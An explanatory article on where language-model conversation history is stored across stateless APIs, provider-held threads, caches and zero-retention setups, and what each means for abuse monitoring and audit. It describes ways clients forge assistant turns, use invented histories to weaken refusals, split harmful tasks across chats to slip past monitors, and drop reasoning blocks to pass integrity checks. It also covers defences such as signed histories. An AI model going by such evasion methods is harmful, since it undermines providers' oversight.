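# Where conversation state is held and what that means for oversight

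## What conversation state is and who can keep a copy

Conversation state is everything from earlier in an interaction that software gives back to a language model so that the interaction can continue. The model, a program that takes in text and produces more text, keeps nothing from one call to the next. A chatbot can answer a follow-up question sensibly because software has saved the earlier turns and supplied them again. That software may run on the servers of the company that operates the model, on those of a business that built a product on the model, or on the user's own laptop.

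Where a conversation is stored matters for oversight because anyone who wants to detect misuse, settle a dispute over what an assistant wrote, or stop a user who breaks the rules needs some record of it. A user who wants privacy needs other people not to have that record. Besides the copy the assistant needs to work, the company running the model commonly keeps a separate one for spotting misuse. The two copies can be held by different parties, kept for different lengths of time, and read by different people.

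### How a chat works

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and writes each reply from a single block of tokens called the context window. *Context windows*, a guide from Claude's developer Anthropic, defines this as all the text a model can refer to when generating a response, including the response itself. The guide compares it to working memory, as distinct from the large body of text the model learned from in training. *Conversation state*, a guide from ChatGPT's developer OpenAI, uses the term for the maximum number of tokens a single request can use, counting input, output and any reasoning the model produces.

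Models do not store what users type. Microsoft, which sells access to models through its Azure cloud, calls them stateless for this reason. At the second turn of a chat, the software therefore sends the first question, the first reply and the second question as one input. The model processes the whole text from the beginning and produces a reply, which the software saves for the third turn. The input grows with every turn. Most chat systems have no memory besides this saved text, according to *Mutable Transcripts* (2026), a paper on chat histories that users can edit.

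The conversation history a developer sends can be invented. In OpenAI's example, one request contains the opening line of a knock-knock joke, the assistant's "Who's there?" and the answer "Orange", and the model continues the joke even though there was no earlier call. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* explains that developers can also write Claude's earlier messages themselves.

The provider is the company that runs the model and answers requests to it. The customer is the business or developer that builds a product on the provider's API (application programming interface, the channel through which one program sends requests to another). The end user talks to the product, and the client is the software on the customer's or end user's side that sends the requests. If a pharmacy chain puts a refill assistant on its website and runs it on OpenAI's API, then OpenAI is the provider, the chain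 is the customer, the patient is the end user and the chain's web server is the client. In a consumer app such as ChatGPT, one company runs both the model and the product. The provider may not be the company that trained the model. For example, Microsoft runs OpenAI's models in its own cloud and states that customers' prompts there are not available to OpenAI.

### Three ways to keep the history

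A stateless API keeps no conversation between calls, so the client sends the whole history each time. Anthropic's Messages API works like this by default, and so does OpenAI's older Chat Completions interface. *Architecting Conversational Data Systems for Stateless LLM APIs* (2026) gives the engineering reasons: providers can spread requests over many machines more easily and keep different customers' work apart. The drawback is that the application has to store the history.

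With a provider-held thread, the provider stores the conversation and the client continues it by naming an identifier. OpenAI lets a client either name the previous response, which links responses into a chain, or create a conversation object with a lasting identifier and return to it from another session or device. Anthropic added provider-held threads in beta on 2 November 2026, according to its *Claude Platform release notes*. These threads expire after five minutes of inactivity.

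Client-held memory consists of notes, files or transcripts that the client stores and can load into a later request. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, keeps a file of notes from previous sessions, such as build commands that worked and mistakes to avoid. According to Anthropic, Claude Code starts a new session by loading the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of that file into the context, whichever comes first. The provider receives only the part of this memory that the client loads. Client-held memory can be combined with either of the other arrangements, since the notes enter the conversation as ordinary input.

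A small calculation shows what changes when the history moves. Suppose a chat runs to ten exchanges and each adds 500 tokens of new text to the request. (The model's replies would add more; leaving them out keeps the sum short.) A client using a stateless API sends 500 tokens the first time, 1,000 the second time and 5,000 the tenth time:

500 × (1 + 2 + … + 10) = 500 × 55 = 27,500 tokens

With a provider-held thread, the client sends each piece of text once, 5,000 tokens in all. Over *n* exchanges of *s* tokens each, a client that resends the full history every time sends *s* × *n*(*n* + 1)/2 tokens, while a client using a provider-held thread sends *s* × *n*, so the gap widens as the chat gets longer. After a hundred exchanges, the totals are 2,525,000 and 50,000 tokens.

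But the thread reduces only the amount of data the customer sends. The provider's server fetches the earlier turns and places them ahead of the new one, so the model still reads 27,500 tokens over the ten calls. The customer still pays for them too, because OpenAI bills every earlier input token in the chain as input even when a request names only the previous response. Moving the history changes who assembles the context. The model reads the same text if both parties would assemble it the same way, but whoever assembles it can also trim or rewrite the history.

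### Copies that exist side by side

OpenAI sorts the data its API stores into two kinds. Application state is data that a feature needs to keep to work, such as a stored thread. OpenAI generates abuse-monitoring logs from use of the platform to enforce its policies, and doesn't use them to answer the next message. These logs may contain prompts, responses and data derived from them, such as automated classifier scores.

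OpenAI can keep logs from an endpoint (one address within an API, with its own function) even when it stores almost no application state there. With the Chat Completions endpoint, the client stores the transcript and resends it, so OpenAI has little need for application state. OpenAI lists none for this endpoint, with a few exceptions, such as spoken replies that it holds for an hour so that a voice conversation can continue. But it keeps abuse-monitoring logs for the same endpoint for up to 30 days by default, and longer if the law requires it or if OpenAI reasonably needs them to protect its services or other people.

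However, OpenAI stores chat completions by default for new accounts unless the developer sets the `store` parameter to false. So "no application state" describes what the endpoint needs to work, and a particular account may be storing more. Even then, the client must still send the history, because the endpoint does not use the stored copy to continue the conversation. Azure has a similar feature, which Microsoft presents as a way for customers to collect real prompts and responses for evaluating or fine-tuning a model.

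Microsoft also separates working data from monitoring data, and control over the two differs. Features that store message history keep it in the customer's own Azure account, where the customer can delete it at any time. Microsoft has a separate abuse-monitoring store so that its authorised employees can review suspect material.

Cached computation is harder to recognise as a copy. A model calculates intermediate values for each input token, known as keys and values, and uses them to produce the reply. Most of the input in a long chat is the same as last time, so a provider can save these values and reuse them for the unchanged opening of the next request. OpenAI calls this prompt caching and says the cache stores the numerical arrays, not the tokens themselves. On most of its models since GPT-5.6, OpenAI charges a tenth of the normal input price for reused tokens and 1.25 times the normal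 price for writing tokens to the cache, and it caches nothing shorter than 1,024 tokens. If the cache is available for every eligible request in the ten-exchange example, the 27,500 tokens cost as much as 9,850 at the normal price.

The arrays do not last long. OpenAI may hold them in encrypted form on the machines that run the model for at most 24 hours. Anthropic keeps them in memory for the cache's set lifetime and deletes them promptly afterwards, according to its *API and data retention*. While they exist, they are still a copy of the user's input. *Shadow in the Cache* (Luo, Shao and colleagues, 2025) showed that someone who obtains an unprotected cache can reconstruct the input from it, and proposed a defence.

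Customers can also keep their own records. Subject to the laws that apply to it, the pharmacy chain in the example may keep every chat in its database for as long as it likes, whatever OpenAI does. Some customers see this as the main reason to avoid provider-held threads. *Architecting Conversational Data Systems for Stateless LLM APIs* argues that an organisation that leaves its history with a vendor loses control over sensitive logs and has less scope to apply its own security policies or comply with laws on where data must stay. Providers also help customers build such records. Since 14 October 2026, Anthropic has let customers send traces of their API requests to a monitoring service of their choice. Anthropic notes that the service's own retention and access rules apply after delivery.

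### Zero data retention

Under zero data retention (ZDR), the provider does not store prompts or responses after answering, subject to stated exceptions. In its standard version, Anthropic promises not to store them "at rest", meaning in durable storage, after returning the response. The text must still pass through the provider's computers while the model processes it. Under ZDR, OpenAI excludes customer content from its abuse-monitoring logs and treats the `store` parameter as false, even if the request sets it to true. Customers need OpenAI's prior approval and are responsible for ensuring that their users follow its policies.

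OpenAI and Anthropic both still keep some data under zero data retention (ZDR). Features that have to store data, such as OpenAI's stored conversations or Anthropic's file storage, are not covered, so a ZDR customer who uses them leaves data behind. Anthropic may also keep text when the law requires it, or for up to two years when its automated safety systems have flagged it. It does not offer ordinary ZDR for its strongest models unless it expressly authorises an exception. OpenAI scans images as they arrive and keeps any that its classifier marks as possible child sexual abuse material, so that a person can review them.

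ZDR also does not end monitoring, since a classifier can examine a request as it passes through and store nothing. Microsoft says that even when it has turned off monitoring storage for a customer, it may still review prompts and responses automatically in real time, and it can limit the customer's access if it sees signs of severe or recurring abuse. Under ZDR, a provider mostly loses the ability to review past prompts and responses. OpenAI has begun to offer a way around this by keeping the monitoring record in storage that the customer controls.

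### Four questions about any arrangement

The provider of a stateless API can still monitor across turns within one conversation, because each request includes the history. Connecting separate conversations is harder, because the provider needs records that last long enough to compare and a way to tell which ones belong together. Someone who splits a harmful task over ten new chats may send ten requests that each look innocent. Help Net Security's *OpenAI previews privacy-focused system for detecting AI misuse* reported in August 2026 that OpenAI's existing safeguards for zero-data-retention (ZDR) customers evaluated requests individually, and that the new system was meant to analyse related activity together.

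Reconstructing events afterwards requires a surviving copy of the conversation and some reason to trust it. *VCT* (2026), which proposes a system for making chat transcripts verifiable, considers dishonesty by both users and providers. A user might disclose only part of a conversation or invent context to blame the provider for a bad answer. A dishonest provider might forge, delete or alter prompts and replies, or leave things out of an exported transcript. A single copy held by one interested party is weak evidence, particularly when the API lets a client write the assistant's lines.

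A provider can enforce its rules by refusing a request or suspending an account, but the account usually belongs to a customer that may have thousands of end users, and the provider cannot tell them apart. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends, but does not require, that customers attach a safety identifier to each request. The identifier is a scrambled username or email address that stays the same for each person without revealing who they are. Anthropic launched a comparable feature, user profiles, on 20 October 2026, so that a penalty can apply to one of a customer's own clients instead of the whole organisation. The customer knows its end users and can block one directly, if it notices the problem and wants to act.

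A company that stores conversation text may still limit what its staff can read. Microsoft stores text for human review, but its reviewers can open only text that the monitoring system has flagged or that forms part of a potentially abusive pattern. Under one of its arrangements, OpenAI keeps customers' content in encrypted logs on infrastructure it manages and excludes that content from human review unless the law requires otherwise.

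## The client sends the whole conversation with each request

With a stateless API such as Anthropic's Messages API or OpenAI's Chat Completions, the provider has only the client's account of the earlier conversation.

### What a request contains

In one of Anthropic's examples, the user opens with "Hello, Claude", Claude answers "Hello!", and the user then asks for a description of large language models. The request that carries this last question has three fields:

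- `model` names the model that should reply, in this case Claude Opus 5.5.
- `max_tokens` limits the length of the reply, here to 1,024 tokens.
- `messages` holds the conversation as a list of three entries. Each entry has a `role` (user or assistant) and its `content`, which is either plain text or a list of blocks, such as an image or the result of a tool.

Developers can add a `system` field for standing instructions and a `tools` field that describes functions the model may call. The pharmacy chain might use the `system` field to restrict its assistant to questions about refills. On recent models, developers can also insert a new system instruction partway through the message list, with the same authority as the original ones.

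Each reply contains a new identifier, a list of content blocks, a reason for stopping and a count of tokens. Anthropic counted 12 input tokens for the first request and 30 for the second, which included the earlier exchange. The developer's code copied the word "Hello!" from the first reply into the second request, but not the reply's identifier.

A Chat Completions request also has a `model` field and a list of `messages` with roles. The main difference in layout is that standing instructions go into the list as a separate message. The client assembles the list in both APIs, so the oversight problem is the same.

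### What the provider can check

The provider can check all the messages the client chose to send as a whole. OpenAI, for example, sorts requests to GPT-5 by risk. If it suspects a user of breaking its policies, it may hold back the reply while it runs further checks, and the user receives no text if the request fails them. An organisation that repeatedly sends high-risk requests gets an error and a warning email. If the requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days, OpenAI cuts off the organisation's access to the model.

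The provider can't see what the client left out. Suppose a patient and the refill assistant have exchanged six messages, and the pharmacy's server sends only the last four along with the next question. The provider receives a conversation with no visible gap. If the server rewrites one of the assistant's answers, the new wording looks as genuine as the old. The request also contains no trace of any other chat the patient may have open.

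Missing messages are weak evidence of bad intent, because applications often drop old messages to save money or to fit the context window.

### Assistant messages that the model did not write

Anthropic allows developers to write Claude's earlier messages themselves, and they most often do this to give the model worked examples. A developer who wants refill requests sorted into "urgent" and "routine" can write three sample requests, each followed by the ideal answer, and then add the real request. The model tends to continue the pattern. Developers also write or rewrite earlier turns when they move a conversation from another company's model, shorten a long history or remove a password that a user pasted by mistake.

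A model receives invented assistant text in the same form as its own. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) asks a model after a conversation whether it wrote all the earlier assistant text or whether someone inserted some of it.

Sometimes a website's visitor controls the conversation history, rather than the model provider or the customer. *When AI Meets the Web* (Kaya, Landerer et al., 2025) studied 17 chatbot plug-ins used on more than 10,000 websites. Some store the conversation on a server or use a thread held by the model provider. Eight of the 17, on about 8,000 sites, leave it in the visitor's browser, which sends some or all of it back with each new message. These plug-ins don't check whether the history has been changed, so a visitor can alter the record of what the assistant said earlier.

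The website's owner would be unlikely to notice, because none of the eight plug-ins showed altered histories in the owner's dashboard. For three of them, the altered messages appeared in the model provider's request logs, which Kaya and colleagues could open with the site's API key. A customer who relied on the plug-in's record would therefore have had the wrong transcript, while the provider had the text the model processed. After the researchers reported the problem, the most widely used plug-in was fixed. Another began to log a warning but remained vulnerable.

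Anthropic has restricted one kind of invented text, the prefill, in which a developer writes the beginning of Claude's next reply. Claude 4.5 and earlier models accept prefills. Anthropic's example asks for the Latin name for ant, offers three choices and ends with an assistant message that reads "The answer is (". Claude adds the letter C. From Claude 4.6 onwards, the API rejects requests that end with a prefill, according to Anthropic's *Thinking*. Anthropic suggests that developers instead describe the format they want in the system prompt or use a feature that forces the reply into a fixed structure.

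The restriction applies only to the last message in the list, so a developer can still write every earlier assistant message as long as the list ends with a user message.

### Signatures on Claude's reasoning

Claude's reasoning is harder for the client to invent than the rest of the history. Recent Claude models can reason in writing before they answer, and the API returns this reasoning in a separate thinking block. The block's `signature` field contains an encrypted copy of the full reasoning. The client sends the block back with later requests, and Anthropic uses the signature to verify that Claude generated it. Any readable text in the block is only a summary. If Anthropic omits that text, as it does by default on many models, the API ignores anything the client writes in its place.

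In Anthropic's examples, the visible answer is in a separate text block with no signature. A valid signature on the reasoning therefore doesn't show that Claude wrote the answer next to it.

On its newest models, Anthropic also checks what came before the reasoning. According to its support article *Preserved thinking*, when a client sends back a thinking block, the API returns an error if the system prompt, tools or earlier messages differ from those that produced the block. The check applies to every API account on Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. On Claude Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, it applies only to accounts created on or after 31 August 2026.

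Anthropic introduced the check to make it harder to train other models on Claude's outputs (distillation) without permission. Editing the earlier conversation was a common way to extract the hidden reasoning. The check also catches some altered transcripts, although making transcripts trustworthy was not its stated aim. For example, a request fails if the client changes the second message and sends back reasoning from the fourth.

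It also catches legitimate edits. Anthropic acknowledges that developers can have good reasons to change earlier context, and says they may need to adjust practices such as summarising old turns, inserting reminders and changing the available tools. Its developer guide, also titled *Preserved thinking*, covers removing secrets and personal data. A developer who deletes such text from the history must also delete every thinking block after the text's first appearance, and Claude then continues without that reasoning.

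A client can edit the history and still pass the check if the request omits the affected reasoning blocks. Developers can ask the API to drop these blocks instead of returning an error, and except during a series of tool calls, they can leave out the blocks from earlier turns themselves. Anthropic's *Steering thinking* confirms that assistant turns Claude produced without thinking are also valid history. The answer may be slower or poorer, but the API accepts the altered conversation.

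### A signed history

Researchers have found that an invented conversation history can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests. *Detectable Epistemic Attack Layers* (Giovanny, Bayuningtyas and Mukharom, 2026) cites this finding as one reason to protect stored conversations. Microsoft's *Jailbreaking is (mostly) simpler than you think* (2025) proposes two remedies for commercial APIs. The provider can keep limited conversation state on its own servers, as Anthropic's message threads now do, or it can let the client continue to store the history but sign it with a secret key and check the signature on the next request.

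One way to sign a history is to give each turn a tag, a short string computed from a secret key, the turn's role and text, and the previous tag:

tag of turn *i* = *F*(key, role *i*, text *i*, tag of turn *i* − 1)

*F* is a message authentication code, a function whose output nobody can feasibly predict without the key. The usual choice is HMAC-SHA256, which produces 256-bit tags. The provider returns the tags with each reply, and the client sends them back with the conversation. The provider then recomputes each tag from the text it received and compares it with the tag the client sent. It needs to store only the key.

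A toy version with small numbers shows how this works. Suppose a patient asks "Can I take a double dose?", the assistant answers "No", the patient asks "Why not?" and the assistant replies "It is unsafe". Represent each turn by its number of letters, plus 100 for the user or 200 for the assistant. The four turns become 119, 202, 106 and 210. Let the secret key be 237. To get each tag, add the turn's number to the previous tag (starting from zero), multiply by 237 and keep the last three digits. For the second turn:

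237 × (203 + 202) = 95,985, so the tag is 985

Now someone changes the assistant's "No" to "Yes". The answer has three letters instead of two, so its number rises from 202 to 203.

| Turn | Original number | Original tag | Tag recomputed after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 119 | 203 | 203 |
| 2 | 202 | 985 | 222 |
| 3 | 106 | 567 | 736 |
| 4 | 210 | 149 | 202 |

The client still has the original tags, so the provider finds a mismatch at turn 2 and at every turn after it, even though the text of turns 3 and 4 is unchanged. To hide the edit, the client would need the tags in the last column, and it can't compute them without the key. (The toy function is useless as real protection. Anyone could work out the key from the first turn and its tag, and changing "No" to "OK" would leave the letter count, and so the tag, the same. HMAC-SHA256 has neither weakness.)

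*Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) tests such a chain on the logs of AI agents, with a sequence number added to each entry. The test makes five kinds of changes to ten-entry logs, 100 times each: altering an entry, deleting one from the middle, swapping two, inserting a random tag, and forging an entry's tag while copying the false tag into the next entry. The check caught all 500 changes. This mostly confirms that the software follows the formula, because a forger without the key would have to guess a 256-bit tag.

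*Safety Does Not Compose* (2026) gives the general reason. Everything before the first entry that differs from the original is genuine, including the previous tag. The altered entry can therefore pass only if the forger produced a valid tag for an input that the key holder never signed.

Similar checks have worked on conversations. In *Epistemic Policy Divergence in Multi-Turn LLM Contamination* (2026), the application stores a hash, a short fingerprint of the text, after each turn. It computes the hash again before the next turn, and if the two differ, it restores the last clean version of the conversation. This caught all ten altered histories in the test, and the model adopted none of their false statements. Giovanny and colleagues report that their checks found all 126 alterations to stored history for each model they tested, with no false alarms.

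Whom the check protects depends on who holds the key. In these experiments the application does the checking, which helps a pharmacy chain if an intruder changes its database. But if the chain itself rewrites the history, it could make new hashes to match, so OpenAI or Anthropic would have to hold the key to detect the change. *Epistemic Policy Divergence* points out that the hash must also be out of reach of anyone who might edit the text. A failed check can also be useful for oversight. In *A2AS* (2025), a security framework for AI agents, developers can reject a prompt whose hash is wrong and log the full request for investigation.

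#### What the tags miss

In the toy example, the client can send just the first two turns with their correct tags, 203 and 985, and ask a different question. Both tags pass, and the provider cannot tell that turns 3 and 4 existed unless it has recorded that the conversation reached turn 4. *Safety Does Not Compose* handles shortened logs by comparing the log with a separate checkpoint that records its length. A client checking the provider also needs to keep a record. *FlashProve-Next* (2026), a design for proving to customers that an API ran the model correctly, can reveal a rewound or split conversation only if the client keeps the latest value it has verified.

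Storing the latest turn number and tag would take only a few dozen bytes per conversation. But the API would then no longer be fully stateless, and the provider would still have to decide which rewinds to allow. Chat products rewind whenever a user edits an earlier question or asks for a different answer.

Starting a new conversation avoids the check, since a first message has no previous tag. Tags also don't show whether the text is true. Someone who puts a false claim in the newest message hasn't altered the history, so *Epistemic Policy Divergence* found no tampering in such cases. Giovanny and colleagues also found that their checks didn't flag a false claim spread over several fragments that each looked harmless.

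*VCT* tries to close some of these gaps by covering the whole account. It chains each question and answer to the one before, and treats a regenerated answer or an edited question as a new branch. It then combines the ends of all the branches into one value for the conversation, and the values of all conversations into one for the account. Deleting a conversation leaves a marker in place of the old value. Both the user and the provider sign the account's value, which also makes the record more useful in a dispute than tags made with an ordinary secret key. Only the provider can check those tags, and it could just as easily produce valid ones for a false transcript. In *VCT*'s prototype, the security data added 0.9 per cent to the storage needed for 21 kilobytes of text. Keeping the account's state up to date across conversations and devices is a larger burden, which a stateless API avoids.

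#### What signing costs developers

If a provider accepted only signed turns, developers would have to move example answers from the conversation to the system prompt, because a turn the model never produced would have no valid tag. They also couldn't bring in a conversation from a competitor's model, correct an earlier answer or cut private details from the middle of a history. A provider could accept unsigned turns and label them as unsigned, but it would then have to train its model to give them less weight.

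Signing is also of little use for models that people can download and run themselves. Microsoft notes that users with access to the system can change the input freely, so the problem is hard to fix completely without building signatures into how the model takes its input.

### Linking one request to another

Signed turns link the messages of one conversation. A provider needs a separate identifier that stays the same between requests to recognise several conversations as the work of one person. Monitors that add up evidence over time depend on that identifier.

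Every request carries an API key, a secret string that the provider issues to the customer. The key is the most reliable way to link requests because the provider can check it, but all the pharmacy chain's patients may share one. Far more people can share a key when the customer is an intermediary, such as the plug-in companies in Kaya and colleagues' study that handle model access for many websites. Someone determined to avoid attention can also spread requests over many accounts. According to Anthropic, distillation campaigns often use thousands of fake accounts.

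End-user identifiers are more precise but less reliable, because the customer assigns them. One example is OpenAI's safety identifier, which replaced an older `user` parameter. OpenAI suggests sending a session ID for visitors who haven't logged in, so the same person may get a new identifier on the next visit. The identifier also doesn't carry over between OpenAI's APIs or sessions, so the customer has to supply the same value each time.

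Anthropic's Messages API has a `metadata` field in which customers can send a similar user ID. Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* describes a service that lets developers set one ID for an end user and passes it to OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Other intermediaries replace the ID with their own. OpenRouter, which routes requests to many companies' models, hashes the customer's ID together with other data and never forwards the original. If the customer sends no ID, all its users share one identity, and a block that one of them triggers can affect the whole account.

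An honest customer has a reason to send good identifiers, because if OpenAI is highly confident that a user has broken its rules, it can block that user's identifier completely without affecting the customer's other users. OpenAI warns that it cannot currently unblock an individual identifier. It also asks customers to stop blocked users from opening new accounts, which it can't do for them. A dishonest customer could invent a new identifier for every request, so that each appeared to come from a different person.

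Users could prove more strongly that they wrote a message if they had their own keys. In *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system for controlling what AI agents may do, each user has a secret key and signs every message. The signature covers the user's ID, the session, a hash of the text, the time and a random number. A gateway rejects messages that are more than 300 seconds old by default, or that reuse a random number it has already received, so nobody can copy a signed message and send it again. The first verified message also ties the session to that user. A valid signature shows that the holder of a particular key wrote the message, though one person could still register twice. The gateway has to store the random numbers for a while, so even this check needs some state.

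The remaining way to link requests is by their text, which doesn't require anyone to assign an identifier. Providers already compare the openings of successive requests to reuse cached computation. Anthropic holds cryptographic hashes in memory for as long as the cache lasts, and its cache diagnostics feature briefly keeps a fingerprint to compare with the next request. A post on OpenAI's developer forum, *Prompt Cache Routing + the `user` Parameter*, describes a similar method that uses a hash of the first 256 tokens to help determine which server receives a request. A monitor could use the same kind of comparison to link requests.

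A method that links requests by matching their text would have to ignore text that many users share. If every chat with the refill assistant starts with the same 1,500 tokens of instructions, a match on those tokens shows only that the requests come from the same product. A match that continues through several of a patient's own messages is much better evidence of a single conversation. Two separate chats by the same patient would share only the instructions, so this method wouldn't connect them.

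The provider can also detect some edits that are invisible within a single request by comparing the request with logged text. If its abuse-monitoring log contains the assistant's original "No" and the next request has "Yes" in the same place, the provider can see where the two versions differ, but it still has to work out whether the client forged the answer or corrected it. OpenAI could make this comparison only until it deletes the log, and not at all for a customer with zero data retention.

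## The provider keeps the conversation or the agent session

When a provider stores the conversation, it no longer depends on the client's version of earlier messages. OpenAI's Responses API, which the company recommends over Chat Completions, stores each response by default. OpenAI and Anthropic also run whole agents on their own servers, where they hold the agents' tool results as well as the chat. How useful these records are to an investigator depends on how long the provider keeps them and whether the customer can change them.

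### Continuing from a response identifier

OpenAI illustrates the method with two requests, one for a joke and one for an explanation of it:

1. The client sends "Tell me a joke." OpenAI runs the model, stores the result as a response object and returns it with an identifier.
2. The client sends "Explain why this is funny." and puts the identifier in the `previous_response_id` field. It doesn't send the joke.
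3. OpenAI looks up the first response, places the earlier request and the joke ahead of the new question, and runs the model on all of it.
4. OpenAI stores the second response under a new identifier, along with the identifier of the first.

The client can't reword the joke between the two requests, because it sends only a reference to the joke the second time. The client can still start a new chain with an invented history, since the first request in a chain can include assistant messages that the client wrote.

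OpenAI's *Create a model response* lists the fields in a response object, which include the model's name, the developer's instructions, the available tools, the token counts and the end user's safety identifier, as well as the reply. Each response also records the identifier of the previous one, so an investigator who has the last response in a chain can trace it back to the first and check the settings at every turn. Working forwards is harder because a response does not record the ones that follow it. There may also be two branches to find, since two requests can continue from the same response, for example when a user asks for a different answer.

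### A rule set in the first turn

Instructions that developers put in a request's `instructions` field apply only to that request. When the next request refers to the previous response, OpenAI carries over the messages but not the old instructions. OpenAI presents this as a convenience because developers can swap in new instructions at any turn.

Suppose the pharmacy chain sends "Answer only questions about refills" in this field with a patient's first message. For the second turn, its server sends only the new message and the previous identifier. The model then receives the first question, its own first answer and the new question, but not the rule. If the patient asks how much ibuprofen is safe for a child, the model may well answer. The earlier exchange suggests what the assistant is for, but it constrains the model less than the rule would. The server has to send the rule with every turn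 to keep it in force.

The other option is to send the rule as a message with the developer or system role, which becomes part of the history. A test in the OpenAI forum thread *Will developer role messages persist with previous_response_id in Responses API?* shows the difference. The first request contained a system message telling the model that it was a pirate with a secret treasure on Reef Island. The model introduced itself without mentioning the island. The second request contained only the previous response's identifier and a question about where the treasure was. The model answered "Reef Island", which it could only have got from the system message. This was a single test on an older model, GPT-4o, but it fits OpenAI's documentation, which describes the one-request limit only for the `instructions` field.

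When a rule is kept in the conversation history, a later rule doesn't replace it, so the model may receive two rules that conflict. A very long chat can also lose the rule under an older setting that OpenAI has deprecated but still documents. With that setting, when the input exceeds the context window, the API drops items from the beginning of the conversation, where a first-turn rule would be. By default, the API returns an error instead.

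If the refill assistant gives dangerous advice at turn 12, an investigator needs the instructions sent with that turn, because the ones from turn 1 may no longer have applied.

### Conversation objects

A conversation object is a lasting container with its own identifier. It holds items such as messages, tool calls and tool outputs. The client creates the object once and names it in each later request. OpenAI puts the stored items before the new input, then adds the new input and output to the object after the response is complete. A request can name a conversation or a previous response, but not both.

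A patient could start a chat on the pharmacy's website and return to it on a phone two months later, and the pharmacy's server would use the same identifier both times. With a chain of responses, the earlier ones might have expired by then.

The developer's instructions can get lost here too. OpenAI adds a request's input and output to the conversation, but the `instructions` field is separate from the input. The response object includes the instructions, but OpenAI may delete that object after 30 days. Someone who reads the conversation a year later may find everything the patient and the assistant wrote, but not the instructions the assistant was following. A customer can avoid this by sending its instructions as messages or by keeping its own record of them.

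### How long OpenAI keeps the copies

By default, OpenAI keeps a stored response for at least 30 days. The customer can open it in a dashboard or retrieve it through the API. Setting `store` to false turns storage off for a request. Even with storage off, if the client asks for a long task to run in the background, OpenAI writes the response to disk for about ten minutes so the client can collect it.

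OpenAI keeps conversation objects and their items, including the items of any response attached to a conversation, until the customer deletes them. Zero data retention (ZDR) turns off the storage of responses but not of conversation objects.

OpenAI normally keeps abuse-monitoring logs for the Responses endpoint for up to 30 days, whatever the customer does with the stored response. For conversation objects, it lists the retention period for both monitoring data and application state as "until deleted." Taken literally, this means the monitoring copy can last for years, but the customer can remove it by deleting the conversation. Recent turns may still remain in the Responses endpoint's separate 30-day log, because that endpoint generates the model's replies.

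According to OpenAI's *Delete a conversation*, deleting a conversation does not delete the items in it. A customer who has promised to erase a patient's chat would also have to delete each item. The customer would be wise to delete the items before the conversation, since the request to list them uses the conversation's identifier.

Customers may also lose track of what they have stored. In the forum thread *New: Responses API feature*, a developer complained that OpenAI offered no way to list all of an account's conversations. The developer also disputed the 30-day figure, saying that OpenAI kept responses indefinitely by default. OpenAI may have changed both since, but its current wording, "at least 30 days", sets no upper limit. A customer who might have to find or delete a particular person's chats should keep its own list of identifiers.

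Another forum post, *"Conversations" issue with "store": false*, reported in about September 2025 that when developers specified a conversation but set `store` to false, OpenAI did not add the new turns to it and returned no error. If the API still behaves this way, a customer trying to limit storage could end up with a conversation that looks complete but lacks some of its turns.

### Whether a stored conversation is a faithful record

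A conversation on OpenAI's servers can contain words that no OpenAI model wrote. According to OpenAI's *Create a conversation*, a client can start a new conversation with up to 20 items, and messages with the assistant role are presumed to have come from the model in earlier interactions. The client can also insert tool calls and their outputs, such as file search results or a screenshot from a computer the model was supposedly operating, so it could add evidence of a search that never took place.

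Clients can change existing conversations too. OpenAI's *Items* describes operations for creating, retrieving, listing and deleting items, but none for editing an item in place. The pharmacy chain could still change the record of what its assistant told the patient about a double dose by deleting the assistant's "No", or by copying the chat into a new conversation with "Yes" in the same position. After a deletion, OpenAI's *Delete an item* returns the conversation's identifier, its creation time and any labels the customer has attached, none of which shows that an item is missing from the history. The *VCT* proposal, by contrast, leaves a marker when a user deletes a conversation.

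Customers may have the same legitimate reasons for such changes as with a stateless API. Still, they can edit the stored conversation even though OpenAI holds it.

OpenAI can still detect changes more easily than with a stateless API, because every insertion and deletion passes through its servers and it could log them. For about a month, it may also be able to compare the conversation with the separate response object and the abuse-monitoring log. After that, the conversation may be the only copy it has.

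In some of the plug-ins that Kaya and colleagues studied, visitors could rewrite the conversation history. Provider-held threads protect the customer against this. If the pharmacy chain keeps its API key on its own server and sends only the patient's new message, the patient can't change the earlier ones. To stop a dishonest customer from falsifying the history, the API would also have to reject assistant messages supplied by the client, but OpenAI's API accepts them.

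### Histories that last minutes

Some provider-held histories exist only to make the next reply faster.

In the Responses API's WebSocket mode, the client keeps one connection open instead of making a new one for each request. OpenAI designed it for agents that call many tools in a row, and reports that tasks with 20 or more tool calls finish up to about 40 per cent faster. The client sends only what is new, and the server continues from recent responses that it keeps in memory. One connection can carry several conversations at once, in separate lanes. The server keeps only the latest response in each lane and may drop a response that the client still needs.

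OpenAI doesn't write this memory to disk, so customers can use the mode with ZDR. If the client names a response that is no longer in memory and the `store` setting is on, OpenAI may be able to load the response from its saved copy. If `store` is off, the request fails with the error `previous_response_not_found`, and the client has to send the whole conversation again. A failed request can also remove the response it named from memory. A careful client therefore keeps its own full transcript, and an investigator who arrives after the connection has closed will have to ask the client for it.

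Anthropic's message threads are similar. The client sends the full conversation once and then only new messages. After the five-minute limit, the client can no longer use the thread, and Anthropic deletes it within an hour of its last use. If a patient takes six minutes to find a pill bottle, the pharmacy's server has to send the full conversation again, even though Anthropic may still hold the old contents.

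Anthropic keeps the thread's messages, system prompt and tools in memory, encrypted with a key that its servers manage, and never writes them to durable storage. It still doesn't count message threads as eligible for zero data retention (ZDR). For ZDR customers, the API rejects some requests that use a thread, and Anthropic tells them to send the full conversation instead. OpenAI counts its own memory-only design as compatible with ZDR, so customers can't tell from the label alone which kinds of temporary storage a provider allows.

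Google's Gemini Interactions API also lets a client continue from an earlier identifier, but it keeps paying customers' history for longer. When it launched in beta in December 2025, the API stored interactions by default, for 55 days on the paid tier and one day on the free tier.

### What became of Assistants threads

OpenAI first stored conversations for developers as threads in its Assistants API. A developer created a thread, added messages to it and ran an assistant on it. In August 2025 OpenAI announced that it would shut down the Assistants API a year later. It offers the Responses and Conversations APIs as the replacement.

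Old threads can outlast the product they were made for. OpenAI still keeps them indefinitely unless the customer deletes them, in which case it deletes its own copy 30 days later. A business that moved its refill assistant to the new API and forgot about the old threads may still have years of patients' messages on OpenAI's servers. The abuse-monitoring logs for those messages, by contrast, would normally have expired after 30 days.

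### Hosted agents

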